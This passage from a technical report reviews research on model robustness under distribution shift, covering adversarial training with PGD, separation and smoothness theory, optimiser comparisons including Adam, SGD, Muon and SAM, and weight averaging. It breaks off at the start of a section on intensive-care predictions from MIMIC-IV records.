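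No formula gives the inner maximum for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues search for it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One round of training goes as follows.

1. Take a training image x with label y, and start from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
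4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Update the parameters as in ordinary training, using the perturbed image in place of the original.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sgn(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where sgn keeps only the sign of each entry and Π is the projection back into the allowed range. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used an ε of 8 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, with seven steps of size 2. Each step needs its own gradient computation, so a parameter update takes about eight times as much work as in ordinary training.

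The search could in principle miss much worse perturbations. To check, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were tightly clustered, which makes a far worse perturbation unlikely but does not rule one out. Step 6 also needs a justification, because the worst perturbation changes whenever the parameters do. Danskin's theorem guarantees that the gradient at the worst perturbation still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Its assumptions do not hold exactly for these networks, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in the experiments.

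Adversarial training lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered test images from 95.2% to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network scored 45.8% under a 20-step attack. On handwritten digits, where the perturbation limit ε was 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, the adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on unaltered images and 89.3% under the strongest attack. Its accuracy dropped sharply for perturbations slightly above 0.3. Architecture also mattered, as small networks that could learn the digits by ordinary training predicted the same class for every image when trained against PGD.

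### The worst perturbation of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum does have a formula. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the model predict the sign of w·x + b. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is right. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y Σ wᵢδᵢ. With every |δᵢ| at most ε, the most damaging choice is δᵢ = −ε · y · sgn(wᵢ), which moves every input against its own weight. The margin becomes

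m − ε Σ |wᵢ|.

The worst perturbation therefore cuts the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training of a linear classifier is ordinary training with this amount subtracted from every margin, so it favours small weights. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an approximate version for neural networks. For small ε, the adversarial loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus ε times the average size of the loss gradient with respect to the input. Adversarial training thus penalises steep changes in the loss around each training example.

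The table compares two linear classifiers on one image with label +1 and pixel values between 0 and 1.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights | 1,000 of size 0.05, half of them negative | 20 of size 0.5, all positive |
| Sum of absolute weights | 50 | 10 |
| Margin on the original image | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Worst margin with ε = 0.03 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Margin if every pixel darkens by 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 |

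Classifier A draws its evidence from many pixels, and an attacker can push all of them in the wrong direction at once. Random changes hardly ever line up this way, so if each pixel moves up or down by 0.03 at random, A's margin typically changes by only about 0.05. Classifier B withstands the attack, and adversarial training would select it over A.

The last row shows a natural shift, such as a dimmer camera. Classifier A's positive and negative weights cancel, so a uniform change in brightness has no effect on it. Classifier B is more robust to small perturbations, but it fails here because it is only protected against changes of less than 0.08 per pixel (0.8/10), and this shift changes each pixel by 0.2.

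### Separated classes and smooth classifiers

Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered images, as it did in Mądry and colleagues' experiment. Some researchers concluded that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) use a theorem and measurements to argue against that conclusion in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*.

The theorem uses two definitions. Data are r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. A function f is locally Lipschitz with constant L at radius r if, for every x′ within r of x,

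|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · dist(x, x′).

In other words, f changes by at most L for each unit of distance near x. Yang and colleagues proved that if the classes are r-separated, some classifier is right on every input and stays right when the input moves by up to r. For two classes, X⁺ and X⁻, it predicts the sign of

f(x) = ( dist(x, X⁻) − dist(x, X⁺) ) / 2r.

An input x from X⁺ has distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the other, so f is at least 1 there. Moving x by one unit changes each distance by at most one unit, so it changes f by at most 1/r. A move shorter than r therefore lowers f by less than 1, and f stays positive.

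Suppose a blood test reads between 0 and 2 for healthy patients and between 6 and 8 for ill ones. The gap is 4, so r = 2. Between the classes, f(x) = (x − 4)/2, which is −1 at a reading of 2, 0 at 4 and +1 at 6. Its slope is 1/2, or 1/r. The classifier in the theorem has its cut-off at 4, so it still classifies every patient correctly if the error in each reading is below 2. A cut-off at 2.1 would also classify every patient correctly when the readings are exact, but an error of 0.2 could make a healthy patient look ill.

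If a new instrument reads 3 units too high, healthy patients get readings between 3 and 5. The classifier labels everyone above 4 as ill, which includes half the healthy patients if their readings are evenly spread. The healthy and ill groups are still as far apart as before, and a cut-off at 7 would separate them perfectly, but a developer needs data from the new instrument to know that.

Yang and colleagues measured the separation in four image datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 1. One of the four datasets, Restricted ImageNet, contains images from some of the ImageNet classes.

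| Dataset | Usual ε in attacks | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In every row, half the distance is larger than ε, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists for these images. The house numbers meet this condition only after three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257 are removed, and Restricted ImageNet needed a similar correction. The condition is not very demanding, since two photographs count as far apart if they differ strongly in a single pixel. The classifier in the theorem also requires the distance to every possible image of each class, but a training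 set contains only a sample of them. The result therefore removes one reason to think that accuracy and robustness must conflict, but it doesn't provide a way to find the classifier.

Existing training methods fall well short of it. The table shows some of Yang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. Steepness is their estimate of the local Lipschitz constant on test images. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for an image and for a perturbed version of it. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training.

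| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered test images | Accuracy on test images under attack | Accuracy on training images under attack | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% | 93.5% | 26 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 48.6% | 91.2% | 13 |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 52.3% | 78.8% | 8 |

Adversarial training made the network much smoother, but the network withstood the attack on fewer than half of the test images, compared with 93.5% of training images from the same source. Dropout narrowed this gap for TRADES, so Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to current methods. On Restricted ImageNet, a stronger TRADES penalty made the network smoother, reducing steepness from 2,145 to 201, but also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 92.3% to 88.9%.

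The gap in protection between training and test images is a bad sign for natural shift. If protection learned from the training images barely extends to new images from the same source, there is little reason to expect it to extend to images from a different source.

### Why protection within a small ball might carry over

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, make the most direct theoretical case for a connection. Suppose one can pair training inputs with later inputs so that no pair is more than r apart. If moving an input by up to r barely changes a model's loss, its average loss on the later data must be close to its average loss on the training data. Their theorem turns this into a bound, but only for covariate shift.

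The argument is sound, but few natural shifts satisfy its condition. If a new camera sits slightly to the left of the old one, a dark pixel next to an edge may become light, a change of nearly 1 on a scale where the usual ε for CIFAR-10 is 0.031. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds become vacuous for distant distributions and give renditions of ImageNet classes as an example.

The bound also contains a statistical term,

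M · √( ((2d)^(2D/r² + 1) · log 2 + 2 log(1/θ)) / n ),

where M is the largest possible loss, d the number of input values, D the greatest distance between two inputs (summed over all their values), n the number of training examples and θ the accepted probability of error. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the training set has 50,000 images. Even if the exponent were only 2, the term would be more than 20 times the largest possible loss, and for real images the exponent is in the thousands or higher. The theorem identifies a mechanism but gives no usable guarantee for image classifiers. Yi and colleagues report that adversarial training helped on corrupted images and on language tasks, but the image corruptions are synthetic shifts.

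A different argument is that adversarial training changes which features a model uses, which could affect its accuracy far outside the ball. Suppose a classifier must distinguish two species of deer. Their fur has a fine texture that raises many pixels by 0.02 for one species and lowers them by 0.02 for the other. The background, snow or grass, differs by much more and matches the species in 95% of training photographs. With ε = 0.03, an attacker can reverse the texture in every photograph but can't turn snow into grass. Ordinary training will produce a classifier that uses the texture, and adversarial training will produce one that uses the background. The table shows each classifier's accuracy, including under two natural shifts.

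| Feature used | Training data | Training data under attack | New region: background unrelated to species | New camera: texture lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Background | 95% | 95% | 50% | 95% |

Adversarial training helps under the new camera but hurts in the new region. Its effect depends on whether the shift disturbs fine detail or larger patterns, and the size of the ball doesn't determine which of these the shift disturbs. The example also shows why accuracy and robustness conflict. When the background is misleading, photographs of different species can differ by as little as 0.04 per pixel, so the data are r-separated only for r up to 0.02, which is less than ε. With an ε of 0.01, the attack could not erase the texture, and a classifier could be both accurate and robust.

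### Adversarially trained networks on new photographs

The adversarially trained networks in Taori and colleagues' study did have effective robustness to changes between neighbouring video frames, the natural shift most similar to a small perturbation. It averaged 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust.

The adversarially trained ResNet-50s had negative relative robustness, averaging −8.5 and −0.7 points. Adversarial training lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that they still made more mistakes on the shifted frames than a ResNet-50 trained without it.

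On ImageNetV2, the set of newly collected photographs, there was not even a gain in effective robustness. Taori and colleagues compared each non-standard model's robustness to PGD attacks with its effective robustness on these photographs and found a correlation of −0.05, so a network's resistance to attacks gave practically no information about how well it would perform on the new photographs.

The results on renditions were much better. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7, so it passed both of Taori and colleagues' tests. It also had extra layers that remove noise from its internal features, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gain. Another network, trained with AdvProp, which uses ordinary and adversarial images together, had an effective robustness of 7.5 points. Its accuracy on renditions was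 57.8%, the highest of any model without extra training data.

The clearest gains appeared on renditions, which Yi and colleagues give as an example of a shift their theorem does not cover. The theorem's guarantee applies only to tiny changes, so it cannot explain these gains. One possible explanation, based on the deer example, is that a painting or cartoon changes an object's fine texture but usually keeps its outline, so a network that adversarial training has made less reliant on fine texture loses less accuracy. The experiments on renditions did not test this directly.

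Xin and colleagues compared training objectives under the same evaluation procedure, using ResNet-18 networks for the photographs. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the reported uncertainty.

| Test | Ordinary training (ERM) | Adversarial training | One perturbation per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras at a new location | 42.6 ± 0.9 | 42.6 ± 0.3 | 42.7 ± 0.7 |
| Objects in new contexts | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 70.5 ± 0.7 | 72.6 ± 1.7 |
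| Images in a new style, such as sketches | 81.5 ± 0.0 | 82.0 ± 0.2 | 82.0 ± 0.1 |
| Digits whose colour is a misleading cue (synthetic) | 58.5 ± 0.3 | 57.9 ± 0.4 | 68.4 ± 2.0 |

Adversarial training made no difference at new camera locations, the test closest to deployment. It was slightly better than ordinary training on new styles and slightly worse on objects in new contexts, in line with the deer example. These differences are only weak support because they are small and the figures for ordinary training come from earlier publications.

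The last column shows results for Xin and colleagues' own method, which computes one perturbation for all images from the same source, such as a camera location, instead of one for each image. They reason that images from one source share a background, so a shared perturbation will mostly disturb that background and train the network to ignore it. The method gained ten points on the coloured digits but at most half a point on the three sets of photographs.

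Allowing perturbations large enough to cover natural shifts does not work either. On the objects in new contexts, Xin and colleagues' method scored 72.6% with small perturbations and between 64.6% and 67.9% with perturbations about a hundred times as large. They attribute the drop to damage to the features that identify the object. A related method by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, which penalises the size of a perturbation instead of capping it, scored 26.1% on the wildlife cameras, more than 16 points below ordinary training.

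### Gains on bird recordings

The strongest recent evidence that adversarial training helps under natural shift comes from audio. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained models on recordings made by aiming a microphone at one bird, then tested them on recordings from fixed devices in the field, where species overlap and there is more background noise. This natural shift is realistic because conservation projects use such devices to monitor wildlife.

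The two models tested have the same convolutional base. ConvNeXt has an ordinary final layer, while AudioProtoPNet compares each sound with learned examples of each species. The score is class mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks recordings that contain a species above those that don't, averaged over species. A perfect ranking scores 1. Adversarial training raised the average score over seven test sets from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt and from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet.

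The gains varied by test set. On PER, a difficult set with a lot of background noise, AudioProtoPNet improved from 0.25 to 0.32. On NBP, where both models already scored 0.68, adversarial training changed the score by at most 0.01. On UHH, ConvNeXt fell from 0.24 to 0.23 and AudioProtoPNet stayed at 0.25. Heinrich and colleagues also estimated how far each test set was from its training data and found that gains tended to be larger where the shift was larger. The rank correlation was 0.43 for the best-scoring version of adversarial training and 0.75 for another, which perturbs a sound to change the model's internal representation of it. With only seven test sets, neither correlation is statistically significant at the usual level.

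Relative robustness was positive here, unlike on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. Effective robustness is unknown, because measuring it would require a comparison with accuracy on held-out recordings like those used for training.

Adversarial training seems to have improved performance on field recordings by acting as a form of data augmentation, that is, training on altered copies of the data. Protection within the ball can't explain the improvement. Heinrich and colleagues trained with perturbations of up to 0.1, but every model lost more than 99% of its performance under attacks half that size that aimed to raise the loss. The adversarially trained models resisted attacks better than the others only when the attacks were much weaker. One likely cause of this weakness is that the researchers saved computation by finding each perturbation in a single step. Mądry and colleagues had found that networks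 trained against large single-step perturbations did not withstand PGD.

Besides perturbing the inputs, the method perturbed the model's weights during training and penalised differences between the outputs for original and perturbed sounds. Any of these parts could be responsible for some of the gain. The approach makes training slower but adds no computation when the finished model runs. Heinrich and colleagues caution that the best settings may differ for other kinds of sound and call for studies in field deployments.

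### Training on learned models of weather and lighting

If pixel-by-pixel perturbations are the wrong kind of change, a developer can replace them with changes that resemble the expected shift. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, do this with a function G(x, δ) that takes a photograph x and returns the same scene under a different condition. The number or vector δ now sets the condition, for instance how much snow is falling. The objective becomes

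min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, G(x, δ), y) ],

where Δ is the range of conditions to prepare for. A snowfall changes many pixels by large amounts, so it lies far outside the usual ball around x, but a small change in δ can produce it. In the example with two linear classifiers, the developer would let δ be the brightness of the whole image, and training would then reject classifier B.

For some conditions, such as rotation, a programmer can write G directly. No formula turns a sunny street into a snowy one, so Robey and colleagues train a generative model, a network that produces images, on unlabelled pictures of both conditions. They then train the classifier on the images it generates, either searching for the condition with the highest loss or adding images with varied conditions to the training data.

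The approach was tested on twelve datasets, including road signs in snow, rain and haze, and house numbers under different brightness and contrast. It did better than ordinary training, standard adversarial training and data augmentation, with gains of up to 20 to 30 points over the best existing classifiers. Two learned models of variation could be combined to prepare a classifier for two changes at once. A model of variation learned on one dataset also helped on another that had not been used to train it, so a developer might learn the effect of snow from public photographs.

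These gains are far larger than those of ordinary adversarial training on natural shifts, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The 30-point figure is a maximum, and it comes from subsets of ImageNet-C, which consists of existing photographs with artificial snow, frost or altered contrast. That counts as a synthetic shift in this report, even though it imitates weather. The method also requires the developer to know which condition to expect and to have images of it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the same framework and describes robustness to natural variation as still not thoroughly studied by adversarial robustness researchers.

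Training on learned variation requires more data than changing the objective but less than retraining, because it needs only unlabelled inputs from the new condition. When G adds snow to an image of a stop sign, the image keeps its old label, so the classifier learns to recognise stop signs in snow. Under a concept shift, the old labels are wrong, and the method reinforces the outdated relation between inputs and labels.

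## Five optimisers compared on shifted data

Adversarial training changes the training objective, but a developer can instead keep the objective and change only the optimiser, which may produce a different model with the same average loss. Switching optimiser needs no new data and usually little extra computation, so even a small gain in robustness could justify it.

### Two update rules

SGD with momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients in which older ones count less. If gₜ is the gradient at step t, η the learning rate and γ a number between 0 and 1, each parameter θ changes by

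vₜ = γvₜ₋₁ + ηgₜ, θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − vₜ.

Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, s, of its square:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ, sₜ = β₂sₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²,

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η · m̂ₜ / (√ŝₜ + ε).

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. The constant ε prevents division by zero, and a common default is 10⁻⁸.

Suppose the gradient g stays at 1 for one parameter and at 0.01 for another. Under Adam, m̂ settles at g and √ŝ at |g|, so the step is ηg/(|g| + ε).

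| Rule | Step where the gradient is 1 | Step where it is 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, γ = 0.9 | 10η | 0.1η | 100 to 1 |
| Adam, ε = 10⁻⁸ | η | η | about 1 to 1 |
| Adam, ε = 10⁻³ | 0.999η | 0.909η | 1.1 to 1 |
| Adam, ε = 1 | 0.5η | 0.0099η | about 50 to 1 |

Adam is adaptive because it rescales each parameter's step by the size of that parameter's gradients. This rescaling disappears as ε grows. For very large ε, Adam's step is close to ηm/ε, which is the step SGD takes with momentum β₁ and learning rate η(1 − β₁)/ε.

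This difference between SGD and Adam could make a model more or less robust. If a weight on the background of a photograph has a large gradient and a weight on the animal's shape has a small one, SGD may fit the training data through the background before the shape weight has moved much, whereas Adam moves both from the start. But a small gradient can also come from noise peculiar to the training set, and then Adam learns the noise faster than SGD does.

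### The design of the study

*Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) compares five optimisers using more than 20,000 trained models. Three are non-adaptive: plain SGD, SGD with momentum, and Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient at the point momentum is carrying the parameters towards. The other two, RMSProp and Adam, are adaptive.

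They used ten datasets. Seven of them have natural shifts:

- VLCS combines photographs from four older collections.
- PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet contain images in several styles, such as photographs, paintings and clip art.
- TerraIncognita contains wildlife pictures from cameras at different locations.
- Amazon reviews come with star ratings to predict, and the score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile.
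- CivilComments contains online comments to sort into toxic and non-toxic, and the score is the accuracy for the worst demographic group.

The other three are constructed. Two consist of handwritten digits, rotated in one and coloured in the other, and the Backgrounds Challenge gives ImageNet photographs new backgrounds. Most image tasks used a ResNet-50, and the text tasks used DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer. Two further runs, a ResNet-20 on the coloured digits and a vision transformer on PACS, bring the total to twelve tasks.

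An automatic search chose the learning rate, momentum, weight decay and other settings, using the results of earlier trials to pick the next ones. It ran at least 200 trials for each optimiser tested on each of the ten datasets, and often more for Adam than for SGD (699 against 399 on Office-Home). Adam's ε ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³. The best Adam models also beat the published Adam results for all seven image sets from the DomainBed collection, so poor tuning of Adam is unlikely to explain the results below.

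### Results by dataset

Naganuma and colleagues selected models in two ways. When they chose models by their scores on the shifted data, which a developer could not know in advance, the best non-adaptive optimiser beat the best adaptive one in 10 of 12 tasks. When they chose models by their scores on held-out data from the training domains, it did so in 11 of 12.

They describe the second count as a comparison at equal ordinary accuracy, but it uses averages over each optimiser's top ten models. Another of their tables matches accuracy more closely because it covers only models in the highest band of ordinary accuracy. In that table, the non-adaptive optimisers did better in 9 of 12 cases. The table below compares SGD with momentum and Adam, in per cent and percentage points.

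| Task | Momentum | Adam | Gap, ten leading models | Gap, highest accuracy band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Natural shifts* | | | | |
| VLCS | 98.2 | 96.8 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| PACS | 85.6 | 82.4 | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| PACS, vision transformer | 90.3 | 90.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Office-Home | 62.7 | 60.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 44.7 | 41.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| DomainNet | 56.0 | 55.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Amazon reviews | 54.1 | 52.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
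| CivilComments | 50.1 | 33.1 | 17.0 | 21.2 |
| *Constructed shifts* | | | | |
| Backgrounds Challenge | 79.0 | 75.6 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Rotated digits | 93.1 | 95.8 | −2.7 | −6.6 |
| Coloured digits | 10.0 | 10.1 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| Coloured digits, ResNet-20 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 0.9 | −2.1 |

Momentum was ahead by both measures on all eight tasks with natural shifts, but not on the altered digits. Its advantage among the leading models was at most 3.2 points on the natural shifts other than CivilComments, well below the eight-point spread between architectures that Wenzel and colleagues found. On TerraIncognita, the task most like a new deployment site, the ten leading models for each optimiser differed from one another by far more than the optimisers' averages did. The matching in the last column is loose, because ten bands cover the whole range of accuracy, so two models in the same band can differ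 by several points.

A high score on a constructed shift can mean little, as the coloured digits show. Colour agrees with the label in most training images and disagrees in most test images, so a model that relies on colour scores about 10%, well below chance. Because 15% of the labels are deliberately wrong, a model that reads every digit perfectly scores 85%. The best RMSProp model scored 89.3%, so it must have used colour in the reversed direction, and only someone with the test labels could have selected it. Naganuma and colleagues think the adaptive optimisers did better here because they overfitted, memorising even the wrong labels instead of learning the colour rule.

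CivilComments has the largest gap, but its shift is from all comments to those that mention one group, not to a later period or another website. Once ordinary accuracy on CivilComments was high, further gains in it brought little improvement on the shifted data. On PACS, however, the last few points of ordinary accuracy brought large gains on the shifted images.

Naganuma and colleagues also checked whether Adam overfitted because it trains faster. Stopping its training early made little difference on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, so speed does not seem to be the cause.

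### Tuning can remove the difference

Adam turns into momentum SGD as ε grows, so it can't do worse than momentum SGD if the search has no upper limit on ε and picks the right setting. Choi and colleagues made this argument in 2019 about accuracy on unshifted data. Naganuma and colleagues accept it, but they capped ε at 10⁻³ to keep Adam adaptive, so their result applies to Adam as people normally run it. When they allowed larger values in a separate experiment, Adam's accuracy on shifted data approached that of momentum SGD.

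Even the cap does not fully separate Adam from momentum SGD, because the effect of ε depends on the size of the gradients. If the gradients are 0.001 and 0.00001 instead of 1 and 0.01, an ε of 10⁻³ makes the first step about 50 times as large as the second. Some of the Adam models in the study may therefore have behaved much like momentum SGD.

Choosing the right ε is also difficult. In a smaller run on PACS, momentum SGD and Adam both had an ordinary accuracy of 96.8%, but scored 87.0% and 83.9% respectively on the shifted images. A developer who tuned ε on ordinary validation data would have had no reason to prefer the more robust setting. They would have needed data from a second site or a later period to see the difference.

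Other choices mattered as much as the optimiser. On the Amazon reviews, lowering the learning rate along a cosine curve brought momentum SGD, Adam and AdamW all to 54.7%. Scores on this dataset can change only in steps of about 1.3 points, so the original gap was one or two steps. On CivilComments, momentum SGD stayed ahead under all eight schedules, by 3 to 12 points. On PACS, three runs of Adam that differed only in their random seed scored 81.2%, 85.7% and 87.1%, a wider range than the average gap between the optimisers. With three training objectives designed for shifted data, including invariant risk minimisation, the PACS gap shrank from 3.1 points to less than one.

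### A contrary result for Adam

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, found that Adam was more robust than SGD on tasks in which an easy cue usually matches the label and a harder one always does. One dataset stacks a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph determines the label, and the digit agrees with it in 95% of training images. On the worst group of test images, where the two can disagree, a network trained with SGD scored 0.8% and one trained with Adam scored 14.2%.

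Both networks relied mostly on the digit, but the one trained with Adam had learned more about the vehicles. When the researchers refitted only the last layer on balanced data, the scores rose to 71.0% with SGD and 84.7% with Adam. This small amount of retraining helped far more than changing the optimiser, and it helped most when combined with Adam.

Their explanation is that SGD has a simplicity bias. They analysed a two-layer network on artificial data where the best boundary between two classes has a bend. Under gradient descent, every neuron lined up with the most informative input, which gave a straight boundary. Under a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, the weaker second input got a full-sized step, as in the two-gradient example, so the neurons used it too and the boundary bent.

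The stacked images are synthetic, but Vasudeva and colleagues also report better worst-group accuracy with Adam on four standard benchmarks, including CivilComments, where Naganuma and colleagues found Adam far worse. The dataset alone can't explain opposite rankings, so the cause is probably the starting model, the tuning or how models were selected. The CivilComments gap, the largest in the 2022 study, is therefore its least secure. SGD's smaller advantage on new cameras and new styles has not been directly contradicted in this way, and Vasudeva and colleagues do not claim that Adam is always better.

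### Large transformers and Muon

For large language models, the choice between SGD and Adam is mostly theoretical. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) left SGD out of its language experiments because SGD does not train GPT-style models effectively. The transformers in the 2022 study were small, and the evidence from them is mixed, with a wide gap on CivilComments and almost none on PACS. In a separate test on Amazon reviews, AdamW, which is more commonly used for transformers than Adam, averaged 53.3%, the same as momentum SGD. These results might inform how someone fine-tunes a transformer, but they provide very little evidence about how to pretrain one.

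The newer alternative is Muon, which several developers now use to train large language models. It works on each weight matrix as a whole. If the running average of the gradient matrix has the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ, Muon updates the weights by

W ← W − ηUVᵀ.

Dropping Σ gives every direction in the gradient the same strength, so directions with singular values of 1 and 0.01 get equal steps. This is much like Adam, which gives parameters steps of similar size even when their gradients differ in scale.

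Ruan and colleagues tuned each optimiser separately and held the architecture, data and training budget fixed. They measured accuracy on ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of artificial corruption. A ResNet-18 scored 28.5% with Adam, 31.9% with SGD and 32.2% with Muon. A small vision transformer scored 54.1% with Adam, 49.2% with SGD and 55.8% with Muon. Whether SGD or Adam did better depended on the architecture, which may be why Naganuma and colleagues' results, mostly from convolutional networks on images, favoured SGD. On text with artificial typing errors, a GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 37.9 with Muon and 39.7 with Adam.

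All of these shifts are synthetic, and in Taori and colleagues' testbed, robustness to corruptions was a poor predictor of robustness to new photographs. The scores also do not separate robustness from a general gain in accuracy. Ruan and colleagues ran transfer experiments that are closer to a developer adapting an old model to new data. They froze the image networks and trained a new final layer on satellite images, flowers, food or cars. Muon's features gave the best average accuracy in every case, though often by less than a percentage point.

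Other recent work gives less support to a general advantage for Muon. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that SGD did best on ImageNet, and attributes this partly to Muon's sensitivity to the learning rate and other settings. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that on a small artificial task, transformers trained with Muon, Adam or AdamW seemed to miss the structure shared by different versions of the task. It also uses altered training schedules to try to recover the effect of SGD's more gradual learning.

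### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss. *Domain-Inspired Sharpness-Aware Minimization Under Domain Shifts* (2024) gives its objective as

min over w of max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of E[ L(w + e) ],

where w is the parameters, e a change to them and ρ the largest change allowed. This has the same form as adversarial training, except that the perturbation applies to the parameters and not to the input. Strictly, it is a change of objective, though people usually list SAM among the optimisers. At each step, the method moves the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original parameters. That takes two gradient computations instead of one.

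A flatter minimum should help if a shift in the data moves the lowest point of the loss only a little. If the loss near a solution is 50w², a displacement of 0.1 raises it by 0.5. If it is 0.5w², the same displacement raises it by only 0.005. But a natural shift may not act like a small displacement. Vasudeva and colleagues cite earlier work in which flatness did not predict accuracy on shifted data and was sometimes associated with lower accuracy.

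Naganuma and colleagues tested SAM on two natural shifts. On PACS, its ordinary accuracy was 97.5%, against 96.8% for momentum SGD, but its accuracy on the shifted images was 86.7%, against 87.0%. On the Amazon reviews, SAM raised ordinary accuracy from momentum SGD's 72.5% to 73.4% and the tenth-percentile score from 53.3% to 54.0%, which is within the variation between runs. SAM beat Adam on both datasets, so a study with only Adam as its baseline would have reported a clear gain. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) compared eight SAM variants and concluded that SAM can improve accuracy on shifted data and that the strongest variants improve it further.

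### Averaging weights

A developer can also combine finished models. Stochastic weight averaging takes the mean of the parameters at several points late in training. Another version mixes a pretrained model θ₀ with its fine-tuned version θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, with α between 0 and 1.

A linear example shows why this might help. Suppose a model scores a wildlife photograph by adding weighted evidence from the animal's shape and from the background, and is right when the total is positive. In a photograph from a familiar place, the animal is half hidden, so the shape evidence is −0.5, but the background evidence is +1. In a photograph from a new place, the shape evidence is +1 and the background evidence is −1.

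| Model | Weights on shape and background | Familiar place | New place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 and 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 and 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Average (α = 0.5) | 1 and 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Averaging the two models removes the one mistake that each makes on its own. In a deep network, averaging the weights gives different results from averaging the scores, and a blend of two unrelated networks is usually useless. Weight averaging works best when the two models have remained close, as they often do when one is a fine-tuned copy of the other.

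Fridovich-Keil and colleagues counted such blends of CLIP among the few image models with effective robustness. Blending requires no further training, but choosing α well requires some shifted data, for the same reason as choosing ε. Averaging models from successive periods has worked less well, and when Madaan and colleagues tried it, the result did not consistently beat the latest model.

*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) connects a language model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon by a path of intermediate parameters. The path was trained on one body of text, and the models along it were tested on another. On the unfamiliar text, part of the path always had a lower loss than the weighted average of the losses at its two ends. A model can meet this condition without beating the better of the two end models. If the ends have losses of 3.0 and 4.0, a midpoint with a loss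 of 3.4 is below their average of 3.5, but a developer would still do better to deploy the first model.

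## Intensive-care predictions in Boston: robust training against newer data

Hospital records are usually dated, so training can use the dates to look for patterns that held in every past period, in the hope that they will continue to hold. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) compared several training objectives of this kind with a simpler alternative, ordinary training on newer records. The data are tabular and the shift happens over time, so the test is closer to everyday deployment than most image benchmarks.

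### Four periods and four predictions

The records come from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. To protect privacy, the database dates each patient only to a three-year period: 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 or 2017–2019. Guo and colleagues included adults who spent at least four hours in intensive care and picked one stay at random for each, which gave between 9,042 and 10,289 patients per period.

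Four hours after admission, a model had to predict four outcomes:

- death in hospital within 7 days
- a stay of more than three further days
- the start of invasive ventilation within 24 hours
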